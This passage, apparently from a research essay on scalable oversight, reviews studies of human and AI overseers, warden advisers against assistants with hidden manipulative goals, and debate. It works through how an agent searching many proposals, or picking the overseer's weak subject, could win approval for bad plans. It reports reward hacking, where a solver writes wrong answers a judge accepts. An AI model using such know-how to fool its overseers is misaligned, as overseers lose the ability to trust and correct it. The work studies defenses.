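These preferences were probably weak already. The participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, and Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral views. An overseer who had studied a plan for a day would surely notice if the record showed the opposite decision. But much of the feedback that trains models consists of quick choices between similar answers. A rater who gives a fluent reason for such a choice may still have come up with the reason afterward.

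Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Nine of them almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other answer. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and explicitly pressed the model to change it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Replacing a human overseer with a model therefore exchanges the human's weakness for susceptibility to pressure.

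### Several people deciding together

A group of overseers has more knowledge than one person, and someone may notice what the others missed. But social influence and differences in power can silence people who disagree with the majority, as *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes. If colleagues defer to a senior member, an agent may only have to persuade that person. Panels of AI advisers also seem to have limits. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), small panels improved people's accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones didn't improve it further.

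None of these experiments tested a committee against an agent seeking its approval. In principle, the benefit of using a committee depends on whether its members judge separately and have different weaknesses, as the following example shows.

### An agent that can search

Persuasion experiments report average effects, but an agent doesn't have to submit an average proposal. In an invented example, each bad proposal has a 2% chance of fooling the overseer, and the agent can search through 100 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one would work is

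1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If an overseer catches 98% of bad proposals, an agent with 100 of them to choose from would have about an 87% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the overseer's misses are independent. An average effect therefore understates the risk from anything that selects for approval, whether an agent choosing its words or a training process choosing among agents.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 100 proposals are ten ideas in ten wordings each, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If all 100 depend on the same trick, it is still 2%.

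The average can also hide where the overseer is weak. Suppose the overseer falls for 20% of bad proposals in one subject out of ten and for none in the others. The average is again 2%. A search through 100 independent bad proposals in the weak subject would almost certainly find one that the overseer approves, while the same search in any other subject would fail. The overall risk is therefore about 10% if somebody else picks the subject at random, but close to 100% if the agent can pick it.

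Using a committee also changes the figures. Suppose three people vote separately, each has a 2% chance of falling for any bad proposal, and their mistakes are unrelated. A given proposal then has about a 0.12% chance of fooling at least two of them, and a search through 100 proposals has an 11% chance of finding one that does, compared with 87% for a single overseer. If all three have the same weaknesses, the chance is 87% again.

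Real searches can be more efficient than random sampling, because an agent or a training process can build on proposals that nearly worked. They can also seem to find better answers when they haven't. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers. When random labels had made a reward model useless, the answers it picked were no better than answers picked at random, but the scores it gave them still rose steadily with the number of answers it could choose from.

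The 87% also assumes that the agent can tell which proposal will work without submitting the others. An agent that had to try them one by one would fail 49 times on average before its first success, which would give the overseer plenty of warning. The important skill is therefore predicting the overseer's reaction, which Christiano's Arthur is designed to do.

A cost for being caught makes accurate prediction even more important. Suppose approval of an honest plan is worth 1 to the agent, approval of a bad plan is worth 1.5, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that the bad plan fools the overseer, the agent gains by proposing it when 1.5*q* > 1, which means when *q* is above 67%. With a penalty of 10 for getting caught, the condition becomes

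1.5*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > 1

and *q* has to be above about 96%. This would deter an agent that is unsure how the overseer will react. It would do much less to deter one that can predict the overseer almost perfectly.

The penalty also deters less if the overseer often mistakes deception for an honest error. If they recognize only one failed attempt in ten, the expected penalty for failing is 1 instead of 10, and the agent needs only an 80% chance of success. This problem is acute in training for approval, because a failed attempt to mislead a rater usually looks like a poor answer. Training makes that answer less likely, as it would any poor answer, and keeps strengthening the attempts that succeed.

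Penalties work better if the overseer can also impose them after approval. Even an agent that is certain to fool the overseer today gains only 0.5 by choosing the bad plan. With a penalty of 10, the honest plan is the better choice if a later investigation has more than a 5% chance of exposing the deception. But this works only if the overseer can still impose the penalty by then, and if the agent takes into account what happens after approval. An agent that maximizes the approval of each action separately, as Christiano and Demski describe, would ignore later penalties.

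## Helping the overseer: advisers, debate and limits on what the agent may say

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a system that usually acts without asking but chooses every action as though the overseer might review it first. To keep the system from winning approval by misleading the overseer, he would have similarly powerful AI systems help the overseer. They can raise the strongest objections to an action and correct mistakes in the overseer's reasoning. The overseer can also moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Slightly weaker systems can look for problems in the approval process beforehand, which matters most for irreversible damage.

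Christiano thought such measures were plausibly enough, though he would have preferred agents that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. Researchers have since tested both advisers and debate between agents in experiments with people.

### An adviser at the overseer's side

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions, each after talking to an AI assistant. The participants chose which of two candidates to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a company's board and which of three simulated funds to invest in. The assistant was honest in two of the four decisions, picked at random. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund with a high broker's fee.

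Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation as it happened and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't see the assistant's reasoning or block its messages. The assistant and the warden were both Google Gemini models, and the warden was the weaker one.

The assistant with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch, but only 19 for hiring, where it could be due to chance.

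Everyone talked to an assistant, so the study doesn't show how often people would pick the weaker candidate or the riskier strategy on their own. The 30.4% could be close to that rate or well above it. The 35-point difference is still good evidence that the warden helped, because the researchers decided who got one.

It is less clear whether the warden's warnings helped through their content or simply by putting people on guard. In simulations where models played the user, assistants with hidden goals succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain the risk than when it could only signal that there was one. But the simulated users mostly followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

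The warden also reduced the influence of honest assistants, and people who talked to one made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice about the best expected return as possible manipulation, which encouraged people who already wanted to avoid risk. Some of the lost successes did little harm, though, because people who refused the honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the particular files or text it needed.

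Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the agent manipulates. If *p* is the share of interactions that are manipulative, then in every 100 interactions the warden prevents 35.0*p* bad decisions and spoils 8.6(1 − *p*) good ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warden breaks even when

35.0*p* = 8.6(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If a wrong approval costs ten times as much as a missed opportunity, the left side becomes 350*p* and the break-even share falls to about 2.4%.

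These thresholds are rough. The study had only about 240 honest interactions, so the true loss could be quite different from 8.6 points. If it were twice as large, the first threshold would rise to 33%. In the simulations, honest assistants lost 14.8 points with the warden and hidden-goal assistants lost 22.3, which puts the threshold at 40%. An overseer who rarely expects manipulation could reasonably use an adviser for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and do without one for routine work.

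### Two agents arguing before a judge

In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei developed the argument between two agents into a training method called debate. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Rewarding the winner gives both debaters an incentive to expose each other's errors, even if neither is committed to the truth. The method works if lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws.

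Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

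The same study also tested the effect of persuasiveness, though its models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are long obsolete. The researchers made models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. The judges in this part of the study were models rather than people. They answered more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurately when a single adviser was more persuasive.

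The result for single advisers is unsurprising, because a judge's agreement is weak evidence that the adviser is right if the adviser is nearly as persuasive when it is wrong.

In a debate, added skill on one side meets added skill on the other. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. On that scale, the chance that the debater with the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

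where *g* is that debater's lead in rating points. With a lead of 200 points, the right answer wins 76% of the time. If both sides improve by 300 points, the lead doesn't change and neither does the judge's accuracy. If the side with the right answer improves by 100 points more than its opponent, accuracy rises to 85%. Something like this happened in the experiment, presumably because a skilled debater makes better use of the evidence and more of the evidence in a story supports the right answer. If a technique helped the wrong side more, better debaters would make the judge less accurate.

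### Debate with human judges since 2024

An overseer often has an opinion before the debate starts. Khan's judges were unlikely to, because they hadn't read the stories they were asked about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as debater or adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic.

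| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser did the most harm when it argued against people who were right. About half of them abandoned the correct answer. Debate did better than the adviser among people with mainstream views. It also did better among skeptics, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance.

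Carro's results are weaker than they look. The debate group started 10 points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by 9 points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance. Even after a debate, people got more than two in five questions wrong, compared with half if they had guessed.

Carro and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of several judges improved accuracy. A vote among people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so a committee of overseers might do better to vote separately. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only slightly more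 than a quarter of the verdicts.

Other experiments have gone less well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version of debate in which people read one argument for each answer and then questioned the model. The 192 participants knew that the model was usually right. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't and 75% for the model alone. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, but they did on the questions the model got wrong, where an overseer most needs help.

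Debate also can't remove the judge's own biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decided who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style designed to exploit a known bias. This moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The style would probably have less effect in a typical debate, because the researchers kept only debates in which it had swayed at least one AI judge. They also never had both sides use such a style at once, which might have canceled the effect.

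None of these experiments trained the debaters to persuade the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, did this with a Gemini model solving math problems and a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined. When a critic trained alongside the solver argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the known answers.

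Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In earlier runs, the critic's messages grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think training will usually lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The protection may also weaken as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and agent, but all four succeeded less often as the agent became stronger.

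### Restricting what the agent may say

An overseer can also limit the length of the agent's messages. There is good evidence that shorter messages persuade less, since a model held to human length and speed lost its lead over debaters. But people also felt they learned less from it. Kenton and colleagues report a similar drawback: a 150-word limit kept the critic from explaining its objections fully, even when more detail could have helped the judge.

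The case for giving the overseer more time to think is weaker, because the speed test combined the delay with shorter messages, and their effects can't be separated. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra time doesn't deprive the overseer of any information, but an agent that has to wait for every approval gets less done.

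In Khan's debates, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. But the software confirmed only that the words were in the story, so a debater could still choose quotations that gave a false impression. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o's arguments kept about two-thirds of their effect when it was instructed to be accurate. A strict rule requiring citations would also exclude some good reasons, because a strong model may have accurate information that it can't easily cite.

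The most drastic limit is for the overseer to rate an action without hearing the agent argue for it. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows how much difference this can make. In it, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions, and an AI then disputed the correct answer each student was most confident about. After a conversation with the AI, 42% of the students switched to the wrong answer. When they saw only a one-line recommendation from the AI, 17% did.

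The drawback of silencing the agent is harder to estimate, because the AI was always wrong on that final question. But on earlier questions, the researchers found no sign that students followed recommendations given without reasons more often when they were true. In conversation, students who were confident of their own answer were harder to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth. An overseer who never hears the agent's reasons may therefore avoid some bad approvals but find it harder to recognize a good proposal that looks wrong at first. A compromise, which none of these experiments tested, would be for the overseer to rate the action first, then hear the argument, and examine any large change in the rating before acting on it.

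### Training people to resist persuasion

Eight hours of coaching made elite debaters only about one point more persuasive, so training is unlikely to make people as persuasive as the models. Learning to resist persuasion may be easier. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, in which exposure to weakened arguments prepares people to resist stronger ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that this protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover.

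Training can also make people resist requests they have good reason to accept. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 people either played the part of a model in training or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel. It succeeded less often with the trained group in all three situations, including the two legitimate ones, the charity and the hotel. Among people who paid anything, trained participants gave more to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the AI that gave no reason ($43 versus $61). That might mean the training made them more discerning, but this comparison covers only small groups of people who had already decided to pay.

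A short warning seems to be more selective. The one Orchinik and Rand tested halved political persuasion without detectably lowering people's general trust in AI. It could still have made people resist sound arguments, and the researchers didn't test it on factual beliefs.

Practice with feedback can make people much harder or much easier to persuade, depending on whether the AI was right during practice. In the experiment with psychology students, each student discussed four other questions with the AI before the final one. Some learned the right answer after each conversation. If the AI had been wrong all four times, it persuaded 21% of the students who received feedback to give up a correct answer to the final question, compared with 48% of those who didn't. If it had been right all four times, it persuaded 67% of students with feedback and 38% of those without.

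Feedback made students more cautious with an unreliable AI and more trusting of a reliable one. When the reliable AI was finally wrong, it badly misled the students who had been using it. Training for overseers should probably include agents that are right for a long time before they make a serious mistake.

### Helpers that share the agent's faults

A helper can only warn the overseer about something it notices. Developers may train the helper and the agent in similar ways on similar data, so both could find the same bad argument convincing. With one warden, hidden-goal assistants succeed 30.4% of the time. If a second warden cut that rate by the same proportion as the first did, it would fall to about 14%. If the second warden missed everything the first one missed, the rate would stay at 30.4%.

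A helper can be useful even if it is closely related to the agent. The warden that protected people came from the same family of models as the assistant, and in Kenton's experiment one model played both solver and critic. A model can often find a mistake in work it might have produced itself, especially if it is rewarded for doing so, but it is much less likely to find one that comes from a false belief it shares with the agent.

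Experiments with AI judges suggest that panels benefit from variety among their members. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss debates before giving their verdicts. During the discussion, the accuracy of panels of different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, but did the reverse in the mixed panels. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic profiles, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

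Using a model as the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That decline could be due to chance.

A helper can also mislead the overseer. People in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and they had no second adviser to warn them if it was wrong. Debate addresses this by giving each side an opponent. An overseer with a single adviser needs some other reason to trust it, and may prefer a weaker but more thoroughly tested model.

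Simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a weaker adviser, or "warden", protects the user nearly as much as a stronger one. Assistants with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. But those assistants were following a prompt and had not been trained against the warden. Training an agent for the approval of an overseer who has an adviser would reward whatever persuades the two together.
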